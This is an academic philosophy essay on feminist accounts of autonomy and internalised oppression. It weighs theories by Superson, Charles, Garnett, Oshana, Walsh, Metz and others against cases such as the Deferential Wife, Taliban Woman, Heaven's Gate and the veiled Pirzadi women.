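Ann Cudd's definition of deformed desires, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to identify these features. On this definition, an oppressed person comes to want what oppresses her and turns away from goods, and even needs, that she would want if she were not oppressed. An agent who appreciates her equal worth has as much reason to avoid her own oppression as anyone else's, and no reason to give up important goods merely because she is the one who would enjoy them. If she wants her interests to count for less than her husband's, her desire conflicts with her own judgement that she is his equal.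 So the fault that Superson's condition identifies seems to be inconsistency rather than ignorance.

The origin of a deformed desire seems to matter less than its content. A man may take up carpentry in prison, where there is nothing else to do, and go on loving it after his release. Unjust conditions would have produced his desire, but he could have it while fully appreciating his own worth. Someone's desire to be a slave is different because of what she wants.

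Someone could reply that full information already includes the fact that all people have equal worth. But then the ordinary tests would contain a moral condition too, and Superson would only have made it explicit. People can also know this fact without appreciating it. Many people sincerely say that everyone is equal but apologise whenever they need anything.

It is harder to say why a *rational* person must appreciate her equal worth. A Kantian thinks that whatever gives other people their worth, such as their capacity to reason, gives her the same worth, so she would be inconsistent if she respected it only in them. A critic can reply that she then makes a moral error in undervaluing herself, but need not have reasoned badly from her own values. Even if Superson is right about rationality, we need a further argument to show that servile desires are not autonomous. People seem able to want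 irrational things autonomously, as when someone spends his savings on lottery tickets knowing the odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminists who work on rational choice tend to assume that deformed desires are neither rational nor autonomous, or at least that they arise only where autonomy is already damaged.

### Babbitt on objective interests

Susan Babbitt is also sceptical of what information can do, arguing in a 1993 essay on feminism and objective interests that the Deferential Wife would still choose deference under ideal information. She would have to interpret that information as the person she is now, and habitual servility defines her sense of self. She could read any number of accounts of independent women and conclude that such lives are fine for other women but not for her.

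Babbitt thinks the wife needs an experience that transforms her. Suppose her husband goes abroad for six months and she has to take over his business. Employees rely on her judgement, and by the time he returns she finds it strange that she ever asked him which curtains to buy. She may have learned few facts that she could not have read in a book, but she now cares about different things. Babbitt holds that a person can have an objective interest in a life she would not choose from her present standpoint, however well informed she was.

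This seems true to how people change, but such experiences can also lead the other way. An independent woman might join a strict religious community, come to love obedience, and say that she finally sees what matters. If we think the business revealed one woman's real interests but the community distorted the other's, we must already have a view about what is good for people. Babbitt can accept this, since she believes that interests are objective. But acting against one's interests is different from failing to govern oneself. Someone who takes up smoking after careful thought acts against her interests, but she may still govern herself.

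Babbitt's conclusion is also very broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denies that a self like the wife's can be called autonomous at all. This would apparently cover everything the wife does, including her choice of friends and her decision to argue with the women's movement. It is more plausible that servility has affected only some of her choices.

### Charles on beliefs that subordinate

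Charles's theory allows for that. In 2006 she had concluded that feminists should stop relying on the concept of autonomy, but *How should feminist autonomy theorists respond to the problem of internalized oppression?* (Charles 2010) develops a strongly substantive theory of it. She builds on Stoljar, who had attributed the problem to women's inability to see that certain norms are false. Garnett reports that on Charles's theory, false beliefs undermine autonomy only if they lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. A woman who believes that her worth depends on pleasing men therefore cannot act on that belief autonomously.

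The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Charles for the view that a preference to be subservient cannot be autonomous. In her 2006 dissertation, Charles argued that critics misread such theories, at least in Benson's early version, by supposing that they prohibit particular choices. Benson objected to the reason behind a choice. A woman may shave her legs or wear make-up autonomously, but not if she does it because she believes her worth as a person depends on attracting men. If Charles's 2010 theory works in the same way, two women could both choose a subordinate role and only one of them would choose it autonomously.

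Charles also says that a woman might be perfectly autonomous in choosing her career and deciding whether to marry, but not in deciding to have a baby or get cosmetic surgery. Webster, in *Socially Embedded Agency*, finds these examples puzzling, because oppression influences women's decisions about careers and marriage too. That is true of many women, but Charles's general point still holds, because it requires only that a false belief may lie behind some of a person's decisions and not others. Which decisions those are can vary from woman to woman. This point also helps her answer Marilyn Friedman and Diana Meyers, who complain that strongly substantive theorists overlook the agency of oppressed women.

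Martin describes a case that fits the theory less easily. A university student performed in pornography in which men degraded and abused her. She told an interviewer that the work had given her back her agency and that she could say no whenever she wanted. Martin points out that she valued strength, independence and control, the opposite of servile values. She apparently did not believe she was inferior, but her choice still reflected norms that encourage women to be sexually submissive.

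Charles could say that the student falsely believed the work gave her control, and that this belief led to her subordination and helped perpetuate oppression. But if factual mistakes count, the theory covers too much. A recruiter might lie to a woman about her chances of promotion, leading her to take a job in a firm that never promotes women. Her false belief leads to her subordination and helps the firm carry on as before. She was unlucky to trust the recruiter, but there is no sign of internalised oppression. The theory works better if it applies only to false beliefs about what women are worth or owe to others, but then it hardly applies to Martin's student.

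### Self-rule and right rule

In *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy*, Benson reports that some feminists object to all such theories because they think a self-ruling person must be free to adopt commitments other than the ones a theory prescribes. If someone counts as ruling herself only when her values are correct, the theorist seems to have confused self-rule with right rule. Garnett compares individuals with countries, which can govern themselves badly. A country does not lose its independence by voting for a ruinous economic policy.

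Garnett doubts that Charles's two conditions help. Suppose I believe that I ought to sell myself into servitude tomorrow. If I act on this belief, I may not govern myself for much longer, but that is no reason to think I am not governing myself today. Charles has shown why certain beliefs endanger a person's future autonomy, but not that a person who acts on them has already lost it.

A Kantian may reply that there is no confusion, because a will governs itself only when it follows the moral law, and the moral law requires the wife to treat herself as an equal. But Garnett notes that if she lacks autonomy because she does not act on principles of pure practical reason, so do many other people. An egoist or a utilitarian may lack it for the same reason. A Kantian can consistently accept that result, but this account does not explain what distinguishes the wife, who seems to have handed her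 life over to somebody else in a way that the egoist has not.

Garnett has a better way to connect the content of the wife's desires with self-rule. Part of governing oneself is not being under the rule of others. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat another's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat creates the same sort of reason. His victim has an equally strong reason to hand over her wallet or to stand on one leg, depending on which he wants. The husband's wishes move the wife in a similar way without a threat.

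This view depends on the content of her attitudes, because it matters that she is disposed to do whatever he wants, but not on whether her values are correct. If a woman believed every falsehood about femininity but obeyed nobody, Garnett would have no reason to say that she practically defers. Another woman could have impeccable views about equality and still do whatever her partner wants. I think he is right that a restriction on content needs some such link to self-rule, but he finds that link in obedience rather than false belief.

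### A moral failing or a failure of autonomy

Hill's comparison of servility with arrogance raises a problem for anyone who wants to turn his diagnosis into a theory of autonomy. An arrogant husband also misjudges people's equal rights, because he thinks his own count for more. We would call him unjust, but we would not normally say that he fails to run his own life. If the wife's mistake about equality is enough to make her non-autonomous, the husband's should be enough to make him non-autonomous too.

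Charles's conditions do not obviously separate them either. The husband's belief is false, it leads to subordination, and it perpetuates oppression. Charles could specify that the belief must lead to the believer's *own* subordination. The wife would then lack autonomy and the husband would not, which seems closer to what most people would say. But both beliefs are false, so falsity does not explain this difference. The explanation is that the wife gives up control to someone else.

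Superson's later work on blame shows that one can criticise servility without settling whether it is autonomous. In *The Deferential Wife Revisited*, she rejects Susan Wolf's argument that circumstances can determine a person's reasons and acts, and Sarah Buss's argument that circumstances can excuse her. Superson argues instead that circumstances can give a victim of deprivation justifying reasons to defend her intrinsic worth, when others can legitimately interpret her acts as a protest against an attempt to degrade it. A servile act is hardly such a protest, so the wife may be to blame for it.

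Superson also holds that deformed desires are not a woman's own. This is compatible with the moral criticism if people can be responsible for acts that are not autonomous, as some philosophers believe. But the criticism does not need the claim about ownership. Someone can tell the wife that she owes herself more respect while accepting that the wish to serve is hers, and the criticism seems easier to justify if it is.

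### Serving as an equal

Someone could fully accept her own equal worth and still choose to serve. Imagine that Ruth, an engineer, gives up her job and moves to another city so that her husband Daniel can run a laboratory there. She keeps house, entertains his colleagues and arranges her days around his. She does this gladly, and he does little in return. In each of the following versions of her story, she does the same things for different reasons.

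Suppose first that Ruth believes wives matter less than husbands. She has misunderstood her rights, so Hill would call her servile. Her desire to come second fails Superson's test because she does not appreciate her equal worth, and the desire would be irrational if she did. Her belief meets Charles's conditions because it is false, keeps her subordinate and helps to sustain an oppressive custom.

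Now suppose that Ruth thinks she and Daniel have equal worth and equal rights. He is working on a treatment for a disease that kills many children, and she thinks this matters more than any bridge she was likely to design. She would have helped a stranger with the same project if she had been as well placed to help. If Daniel belittled her in front of guests, she would expect an apology, and if he asked her to lie about his results, she would refuse. Hill has no grounds for calling this Ruth servile, because she ranks Daniel's work above her own without ranking him above herself. It is also hard to see what inconsistency Superson could find in her, or what false belief Charles could find.

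In a footnote to her dissertation, Charles asks whether a person with adequate self-worth could autonomously choose to be subservient, or whether the choice would itself show that she lacked it. If the choice alone shows this, then no possible Ruth could be a counterexample, and requiring her to appreciate her worth would just be a way of ruling out subservience itself. We should therefore look for other evidence of whether she appreciates her worth, such as how she responds to contempt, or whether she would think it just as fitting for a husband to do the same for his wife.

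Garnett discusses a similar character, the Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but defies his wishes when they are bad for him. She might refuse to help him keep smoking, for example. Garnett denies that her devotion makes her less autonomous. If it did, parents devoted to a baby and spouses who doted on each other would be less autonomous too. He argues that the Doting Wife bothers us because her marriage is unjust. Both spouses look after the husband's interests, neither looks after hers, and the husband takes advantage of this. The same may be true of Ruth and Daniel. Ruth could be fully autonomous in an unfair marriage, and Daniel would be the one who ought to change.

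In a final version, Ruth still regards herself as Daniel's equal, but she has decided to do whatever he wants because he wants it. Perhaps she finds decisions exhausting, or treats obedience as a spiritual discipline, as a monk might obey an abbot whom he considers his equal before God. She understands her rights. Hill could insist that Daniel still owes her a minimum of respect, which she cannot waive, but this limits how Daniel may treat her. Charles again has no false belief to identify. Superson's condition is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a desire to obey someone whom one regards as an equal is slavish in her sense.

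Garnett would say that this Ruth has less autonomy in her daily life, because Daniel's will directs much of what she does. But she may have chosen that life autonomously. He compares such people to a soldier who has always dreamed of serving her country and freely enlists. She then has to follow orders, but she need not think that her officers are worth more than she is. In Clare Chambers's terms, Garnett says, the soldier lacks first-order autonomy but has second-order autonomy. This also offers an answer to what Walsh calls the problem of explaining "the choice not to choose", because that choice can be a person's own even when many of her later choices are not.

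The helper and the obedient Ruth may look alike until Daniel changes his mind. If he gave up research for golf and wanted Ruth to entertain his new friends, the helper would probably go back to engineering, whereas the obedient Ruth would do what he wanted. Garnett uses a similar test to identify what he calls pseudo-deference. A woman who has always wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and a traditional marriage may seem to obey her husband when she has just married a man who wants the same things. She would look for another husband if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda.

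Unlike obedience, devotion can also be fully mutual. Daniel could become as devoted to Ruth as she is to him, and the marriage would be fairer. But if each most wanted whatever would satisfy the other, and both knew it, neither could form a definite wish for the other to carry out. Full mutual obedience is therefore impossible, even if both sincerely believe that they are equals. If the obedient Ruth has lost some control over her life, as seems likely, the cause is her relation to Daniel's will and not a low opinion of herself.

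## Choosing to live under another's power

Ruth does whatever Daniel wants, but she could stop tomorrow and look for another engineering job. If the law allowed Daniel to bring her home and keep her wages, she would be in his power, even if nothing in her mind had changed. On Marina Oshana's social-relational account, being in his power could by itself mean that Ruth was no longer autonomous.

### Control that others cannot take away

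Oshana's account of global autonomy keeps some psychological requirements, such as rational competence and freedom from manipulation, but adds conditions about the person's situation. She must have practical control, meaning the actual power to decide matters important to the direction of her life, and she must have authority over those matters. A steward may run an estate for years while the owner is abroad, but he lacks this authority if the owner can come home and overrule him.

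Unlike Gerald Dworkin, Oshana thinks autonomy requires substantive independence. By this she means that a person must have some social and psychological security, and enough money or other resources that the lives she might choose are realistically within her reach. Other people must also have no arbitrary power over her, even power they happen not to use.

Oshana therefore denies that a contented slave is autonomous, no matter how he became a slave or how sincerely he approves of his life. She says the same of a woman who has thought carefully about her subservience and endorses it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

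Oshana's best-known example is Taliban Woman, who lives in Afghanistan before 2001 and accepts subservience as a religious duty. She is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and cannot travel without a male relative. Any show of independence would bring harsh punishment. Herr reports that Oshana is willing to suppose that this woman is psychologically competent and reflective, and that her initial decision to embrace this life was locally autonomous. But the life is not globally autonomous, because it continues as it does only at the will of others.

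Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2003, has publicly fought against the subordination of women. Oshana nevertheless holds that Ebadi lacks autonomy, because the Iranian state took away her livelihood as a judge and many of her political rights. On Oshana's account, even a will as strong as Ebadi's cannot make up for being subject to other people's arbitrary power.

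Women in freer countries can fail the test too. In a 2014 chapter, Oshana discusses the hotel maids, waitresses and nursing-home aides whom Barbara Ehrenreich described in *Nickel and Dimed*. Everyone depends on others to some extent, so Oshana picks out the dependence that matters by asking whether it puts an important part of the person's life at risk, how hard it would be to challenge, and what she would lose by trying. A waitress who would lose her home if she missed one pay cheque can hardly refuse when her manager changes her shifts. A tenured professor also has to teach at scheduled times, but she can argue about them without risking her home.

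### The prisoner at the gate

Oshana judges autonomy by a person's situation, so she does not have to look for a fault in any particular desire, whereas Sonya Charles and Anita Superson look for one in the wish to be subordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison. On Oshana's account, he is autonomous if he is rationally competent and his circumstances outside are suitable, even though he wants other people to run his life. He loses his autonomy only once he is back in prison.

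The example suggests that a person is autonomous as long as she has the power to direct her life, whether or not she uses it. Elsewhere Oshana seems to require more. Walsh quotes her as saying that someone who "abdicates his choices is not fully autonomous", even if he is still able to make them. According to Herr, Oshana also says that an autonomous person is not disposed to put obstacles in her own way, whereas a man who longs for his cell does seem disposed to do so.

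The difference matters for the Deferential Wife. Suppose her husband cannot coerce her, and she has her own bank account and friends who would take her in. If autonomy requires only having power over one's life, she is like the prisoner at the gate, and Oshana should call her autonomous. If it requires using that power, she is not autonomous, but the verdict then depends on what she does with her freedom, which makes the account less neutral than it seemed in the prisoner's case. The first reading fits better with Oshana's main idea, that things outside a person's mind can take away her autonomy. On that reading, though, Oshana's verdict that the wife lacks autonomy holds only if the husband, or the society around the couple, could keep the wife in her role after she stopped wanting it.

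### Being hard to push around

In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett finds Oshana's account attractive but incomplete. He counts seven requirements in it and objects that she supports her choice of them mainly by appealing to intuitions about cases. When people's intuitions conflict, as they do over Ebadi, a list gives them no principled way to decide. Garnett proposes replacing the list with a single condition, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that it is hard for others to subject her to their wills.

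Getting someone to do something does not always subject her to one's will. A person whose friend asks her for help moving house remains her own master if she could reasonably refuse. The same is true of someone who would approve of the influence once she knew about it. Garnett gives the example of hiring a hypnotist to help him stop smoking. The hypnotist's will is not foreign to him in the relevant way, but it would be if she also planted in him a desire to buy her book.

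Someone can also be subject to another person's will without that person intending it. Garnett imagines a husband who flies into violent rages when he does not get what he wants. He hardly thinks about his wife, so he isn't trying to control her, but her only reasonable choice is to satisfy his desires.

A person's autonomy depends on how easily someone else could control them, not on whether anyone is doing so now. Suppose a man inherits a slave, has no interest in owning one, and mostly leaves him alone. The slave may spend his days as he likes, but he is no safer from his master's control than any other slave, because the law would support the master if he changed his mind. Garnett and Oshana agree that this slave lacks autonomy.

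Garnett calls any property that makes a person harder to control an autonomy trait. Legal protection is one, and so is trust in one's own judgement. To explain why critical reflection is another, he compares two schools that both teach their pupils values they believe in. Enlightened College also teaches pupils to question those values, while Indoctrination High prevents them from learning how. Indoctrination High's graduates will almost certainly go on acting as their teachers intended, but Enlightened College's may revise what they learned in ways nobody planned, so their teachers have less control over the adults they become. Garnett can thus explain the importance of many conditions that other philosophers propose for autonomy, without making any of them strictly necessary.

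Garnett's view differs from some other accounts of external conditions when no other person is involved. Joseph Raz describes a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. Raz thinks she cannot be autonomous, because she has too few options. But the animal has no will it could subject her to, so on Garnett's account she has lost much of her freedom without anyone else ruling her. This distinction seems sensible, since her trouble is quite unlike a slave's.

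The condition about approval creates a problem when someone is willingly subordinate. Imagine a slave who would approve of every order his master might give. If approval prevents subjection, this slave can never be subject to his master's will, and his contentment apparently makes him *more* autonomous. Garnett partly blocks this result by discounting approval that comes from earlier subjection. Slaveholding societies taught slaves that they were unfit for any other life, so a slave's approval would rarely count.

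But a wife might approve of her husband's control for reasons she worked out for herself. Garnett's later account of practical deference deals with this case better, because under it her husband rules her from day to day even if she chose to be ruled.

### An ideal of equality

Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, notes that critics often think accounts like Oshana's are especially open to charges of paternalism and perfectionism. Perfectionism is roughly the view that some ways of life are better than others and that the state may promote them. John Christman argues that Oshana builds an egalitarian ideal into the meaning of autonomy. If people cannot be autonomous while others have arbitrary power over them, then only those who live under fairly equal arrangements can be autonomous. A monk who has vowed obedience, or a woman who values her place in a hierarchical community,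 would by definition lack autonomy.

According to *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman also counts an account as perfectionist if it makes autonomy incompatible with certain values, such as a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. This version of the complaint fits Charles better than Oshana. Oshana can accept that an autonomous person admires obedience, and denies only that he stays autonomous once other people have enough power over him.

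Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense, but holds that other considerations can outweigh our commitment to autonomy. One can judge that a person's life lacks autonomy without concluding that she should live differently or that others may force her to.

Garnett also replies that Christman's criticisms work against social accounts of local autonomy but not against his own account, which concerns global autonomy. Suppose a Western woman marries a Saudi man and moves to his country, knowing that she will have fewer legal protections there. Her choice can be fully autonomous even though her life afterwards is less so, and if we have to respect autonomous choices, we have to respect hers. Garnett's account takes no position on whether the state should permit or forbid such choices. The reply also seems to help Oshana, provided that a person's right to vote and to be heard does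 not depend on her global autonomy. If it did, Oshana's account would deny that right to the people whom oppression had already harmed most.

Paul Benson raises three objections to Oshana. One is that she uses autonomy to explain too much. Patriarchal societies wrong women by taking power from them, but we can call this injustice or exploitation without saying that the women have lost their autonomy. If autonomy does not have to explain everything that is wrong with oppression, we can say that Ebadi has a good deal of it. Oshana could reply that she never meant it to explain everything. But she still needs an argument that the loss of Ebadi's rights is a loss of *autonomy*, and Benson thinks she offers only contestable intuitions.

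Those intuitions vary. Khader (2020) points out that feminists disagree even about victims of racism who join anti-racist movements. Some see them as models of autonomy, others as a central example of its loss. Diana Meyers describes "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who flourish when they have norms to fight against.

Benson's second objection is that feminists themselves taught philosophers to distrust autonomy as a masculine and individualist ideal, so it is strange to base a theory of women's liberation on it. This is his weakest point, because Oshana has replaced the self-made man with someone who depends on others but is secure from their arbitrary power, and the distrust does not obviously apply to that ideal.

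Benson's third objection is that Oshana makes autonomy too rare. Injustice is so widespread that, on her view, much of humanity would lack a significant degree of autonomy. He thinks that most people in unjust societies can still take ownership of many of their values and actions. A defender could reply that autonomy may simply be rare, as good health is during a famine. But people who have lost their health know it, whereas many people Oshana calls non-autonomous make difficult decisions every day and think of them as their own. Her account would be more convincing if she specified how much autonomy they keep.

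Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories may describe different dimensions of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes self-determination, which requires opportunities, from self-governance, which requires skills, and self-authorization, which requires regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Ebadi seems to have plenty of self-governance and self-authorization but too little self-determination, and saying so describes her better than simply calling her autonomous or not. Benson would still ask which dimensions matter for which purposes, because he does not think the disagreement is only about words. Mackenzie's proposal also leaves open whether someone can be fully autonomous while lacking one of the three.

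### Selling oneself into slavery

On any of these accounts, a person may have control of her life and decide to hand it over. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill usually opposed interference because he thought people should be free to run their own lives. But a person who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to give up their freedom permanently.

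Mill's argument is about whether others may enforce a slavery contract later, when the slave wants to leave and the master calls the police. It does not show that the slave lacked autonomy when he sold himself. He might have been well informed and under no pressure, and have wanted the money for his children.

On Marilyn Friedman's account, a person can autonomously make a choice that reduces her future autonomy, because autonomy need not be what she cares about most on reflection. A woman may decide that keeping her family together, or doing what she believes God asks of her, matters more than being able to make her own decisions in ten years. People accept smaller losses of autonomy when they have a child or join the army. If a woman can autonomously risk her health or savings for something she loves, it would be odd if she could not also risk her future autonomy for it.

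Garnett agrees that such a choice can be autonomous, but he thinks the loss still matters because directing one's own life is part of what makes it go well. Someone who freely trades some of that self-direction for belonging or closeness to God has still given up something good, and her life is to that extent "ghost-written". The trade may nevertheless be worth making.

### Choosing again

Walsh tries to explain how someone can autonomously choose not to choose, without ruling out any choice because of its content. She borrows a competence condition from Christman and an answerability condition from Westlund, which she calls dialogical reflection, and applies both at many points over time. A person must be able to see that she has options and connect them to her own life, values or goals. We should ask whether she could do this when she first made the choice, can do it now, and will be able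 to do it later.

A person's history can reveal pressures on her choice that are not apparent from her present situation. Walsh imagines a student who chooses nursing after considering the alternatives and feels comfortable with her decision. Earlier in her life, however, everyone praised her for looking after a sick sibling, and her school counsellor steered her towards nursing. For Walsh, the student's choice may still be autonomous to a considerable degree, but we know more about what limited it once we know this history.

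Walsh describes Sister Mary, a nun who vows poverty, chastity and obedience as a young adult. She intends to obey for the rest of her life, and she may do so, but her vow is only a prediction of later choices that she must still make herself. Her obedience at sixty is autonomous only if she can still see that she might do otherwise. Walsh applies the same rule to the deferential housewife, who may think that refusing to defer would be corrupt or even evil. Her deference is autonomous as long as she recognises refusal as an option and can answer for rejecting it.

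Walsh can therefore accept a lifetime of submission while agreeing with Mill about slavery. The nun goes on choosing to obey, but a slave must obey even after he stops wanting to. His earlier self has tried to take that decision away from his later self.

Walsh's answer is persuasive about the later years but less clear about the moment of signing. She says that autonomy "does not allow" a person to abdicate her future capacity for choice. If she means that selling oneself is never autonomous, she has ruled out a choice because of its result, which she wanted to avoid. It is better to read her as saying that the sale may be autonomous but the slavery that follows is not, at least once the slave would leave if he could.

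Oshana would object that it is not enough to *see* that one could do otherwise. Imagine that Sister Mary's order keeps her passport and would put her on the street without money if she left. She might still understand her options perfectly and renew her vow each morning. Walsh requires that coercion play no part in maintaining deference, so she could object if the threat of poverty keeps Sister Mary there. But if Sister Mary would stay anyway, Walsh would probably call her choice autonomous, while Oshana would say she no longer controls her life. Both could be right, because Walsh judges particular choices and Oshana judges the whole life.

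### Unlearning how to choose

Some groups damage the ability that Walsh wants people to keep. Metz (2025), in *Unlearning Agency*, discusses Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members believed they had to leave their human desires behind to reach Heaven by spaceship. In the mid-1990s several of the men had themselves castrated. Nobody ordered them to, and they were so eager that they tossed a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member found no sign of psychosis and thought his wish was authentic and long-standing.

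Metz thinks these men had gone through a "reverse agential education". Parents normally teach children to see themselves as people who can make decisions and answer for them. Heaven's Gate taught its adult members the opposite. They followed a notebook of instructions for every task, down to the size of the pancakes. They had new names that all ended in the same syllable, and partners watched them whenever they went out. Members learned to distrust their own judgement and came to want no preferences that differed from the group's. Metz argues that agency in a deep sense includes believing oneself to be a competent agent and having a sense of oneself as an individual, so someone who loses these has lost some of that agency.

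Metz locates the harm in how members acquire their beliefs, so his criticism does not depend on those beliefs being false. A group that taught only ordinary truths could still damage its members in this way. He can therefore criticise Heaven's Gate without judging its theology, whereas Natalie Stoljar's original explanation of internalised oppression required the norms in question to be false.

Walsh also does not think that every demanding institution has this effect. A nun can take a vow of obedience and still assess her convent's plans for herself. Modern armies usually teach soldiers to solve problems when no officer is present and to resist unlawful orders. By contrast, a member of Heaven's Gate could not even decide how to cut a pancake. These comparisons help make Walsh's condition usable in practice, since an observer can check whether a group lets people practise making decisions,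 as well as whether they say they are content.

The Deferential Wife may be closer to the nun. Hill's description does not suggest that she thinks herself incapable of deciding. If her husband had isolated her and gradually convinced her that she could not choose a coat without him, Metz could reasonably say that she had unlearned her agency. He finds the same pattern in some abusive relationships.

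Metz is less convincing when he suggests that nobody could rationally, or with full information, want to have their agency undermined. He needs this claim to explain how cults harm people on the view that well-being consists in getting what one would want under those conditions. But if Friedman is right that people can care about other things more than their future autonomy, a believer might think eternal life was worth giving up her independent judgement for. Her belief about eternal life may be false, but Metz wanted to avoid relying on that.

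He allows that someone might knowingly volunteer for such a process. She would be responsible for that decision, because she was still a full agent when she made it. But most members of Heaven's Gate made no such decision. They went to a public meeting about UFOs and had little reason to expect that the group would train them out of thinking for themselves.

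## What follows from calling a choice non-autonomous

Even if Metz is right that the members of Heaven's Gate had lost much of their agency, that would not settle whether anyone could rightly have stopped them. Many objections to substantive accounts of autonomy concern how people judged non-autonomous may be treated. According to Martin's summary, procedural theorists worry that such accounts risk imposing an idea of the good life on women and can justify coercion or disrespect. The same worry applies to Marina Oshana's account, since she too denies autonomy to people who think they run their own lives.

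In her 2014 chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, Natalie Stoljar discusses a case from Harriet Baber. Srey Mom worked in appalling conditions in a Cambodian brothel until a New York Times journalist bought her freedom. She went home to her village but later returned to prostitution. She had come to like some of what it brought her, such as jewellery and a mobile phone. Baber warns against concluding too quickly that going back was bad for her, given her other options. Stoljar replies that choosing the best of several bad options may serve a person's interests without being autonomous. Both could be right, and neither view implies that the journalist would have been entitled to force her to go home again. Whether a choice is autonomous, whether it is good for the person who makes it, and whether anyone may interfere are three separate questions.

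### Prisoners and dupes

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) thinks that two imaginary figures distort discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows oppressive customs only because others force her to. The "dupe of patriarchy" accepts those customs completely. Narayan argues that real women are seldom like either, and her main evidence is the veiled Sufi Pirzadi women.

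These women have plenty of complaints. The burqa makes them giddy in hot weather, and they trip into drains because they cannot see well. Many joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant of much that happens around them. But for many of them the veil is also part of who they are, and they would feel uncomfortable in company without it. Others find it useful because they can go out in old housework clothes when they are in a hurry, or slip off to the cinema after telling their husbands they are going to the bazaar. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, adds that the women depend partly on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity.

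Narayan says that such a woman chooses a "bundle of elements". She wants her elders' approval and a good name in the community but not the heat and the drains, and she cannot have one without the other. Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy. The woman is still making a choice, even if the bargain may be a bad one.

Narayan proposes a minimal standard of autonomy for deciding when the state may use force. An unimpaired adult's choice meets the standard unless someone literally coerces her, even if she is under strong social pressure and has no other morally palatable option. Narayan asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while they scrub their faces clean. She argues that compulsory unveiling exposes women to state surveillance and terror, just as compulsory veiling does.

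The standard seems about right for that purpose, but it is less help in deciding whether a wish is a person's own. The woman whom a hypnotist has made wholeheartedly devoted to serving her husband might well pass, because she is now a normal adult and nobody is threatening her. Narayan also argues that liberals should care about liberty as well as autonomy. If liberty matters in its own right, the state has a reason to leave the Pirzadi women alone even if their choices are not fully autonomous.

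Narayan's description counts against the assumption that women who live by restrictive norms cannot see what is wrong with those norms. It counts less against Stoljar's requirement of normative competence, which many of the Pirzadi women seem to meet. Stoljar replies, as she does about Vasanti, that weighing bad options well is not enough for autonomy.

### Does a demanding account disrespect people?

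Marilyn Friedman defends content-neutrality partly because she thinks a demanding standard will lead people to respect fewer of those around them. In a passage Daventry quotes, she also notes that Western cultures have long associated autonomy with a select few, typically successful white men. If the ideal is demanding, privileged people might again be the only ones who seem to attain it.

Daventry objects that critics who appeal to respect have to say who is being wronged before they have settled what autonomy is. Suppose a critic says that Stoljar disrespects the Deferential Wife by calling her non-autonomous. If this is disrespectful only because the wife is autonomous, the critic has already assumed that Stoljar is mistaken and cannot use the disrespect to prove it. The wife's belief that she is autonomous does not help the critic. A writer who argues that eating meat is wrong disagrees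 with meat-eaters about their own conduct, but respect does not require the writer to agree with them.

Daventry also uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which means giving someone proper weight in deciding how to act, and appraisal respect, which means thinking well of her. Friedman herself notes that many philosophers think we owe people respect because they have the potential for autonomy, whether or not they realise it. If so, a woman who fails to govern herself in some matter is still owed recognition respect. Someone who denies that Luker's women chose autonomously can also give them appraisal respect, by blaming the society that raised them and admiring how they handled their situation. Autonomy comes in degrees on Friedman's theory, so she too must say that many people lack some of it, and saying so does not mean ignoring the autonomy they have.

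Diana Meyers raises a different version of the worry about respect. She argues that if women under patriarchal institutions can be fully autonomous only by devising ways around them, the theory gives too much of the work of fighting injustice to the people whom injustice has made vulnerable. Daventry accepts that oppressed people have some duty to protect their own autonomy, but replies that those who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to help restore it. That seems a sufficient answer, because saying that injustice has damaged a woman's autonomy does not imply that she should be the one to end the injustice.

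Daventry therefore shows that denying a woman's autonomy gives nobody a good reason to respect her less. But Friedman was predicting how people will behave, and people often draw unjustified conclusions. Khader quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, who report that some people infer from relational theories that certain women's choices are "not to be respected". This gives the prediction some support but does not show how common the inference is. Even if it is common, Friedman offers respect only as a tie-breaker, so her argument cannot persuade Stoljar, who thinks that procedural accounts get the cases wrong and therefore that there is no tie.

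### Bad for her, or not her own?

In her 2011 book on adaptive preferences, Khader tried to explain what is wrong with them without saying that people who have them lack autonomy. On her definition, as Stoljar reports it, a person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would not have formed it in better ones. Vasanti's acceptance of her husband's violence fits this definition, but it may still be her own preference, and she may have reasoned carefully about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "weak perfectionist" view. It relies on a minimal idea of what is good for people, which Khader thinks people in different cultures could accept.

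The Deferential Wife may not have an adaptive preference in this sense. Nothing in Hill's sketch suggests that she is hungry, ill or in danger. If something is wrong with her deference, Khader's definition may not capture it, and an account of autonomy or self-respect would still be needed to explain it.

Khader argued that adaptive preferences differ from failures of autonomy even on a substantive account such as Joseph Raz's. She took Raz to hold that an autonomous preference must be consistent with the person's flourishing. A man who chooses to become a bullfighter would then lack autonomy, because bullfighting is dangerous, yet nobody would call his preference adaptive. Stoljar replies that Khader misreads Raz, who requires that a person have many morally acceptable options but not that she choose one of them. A bullfighter who could have been a teacher or a farmer is autonomous, even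 if he uses his autonomy badly. Stoljar adds that anyone whose preference meets Khader's definition formed it because she lacked decent options, and so also fails Raz's test.

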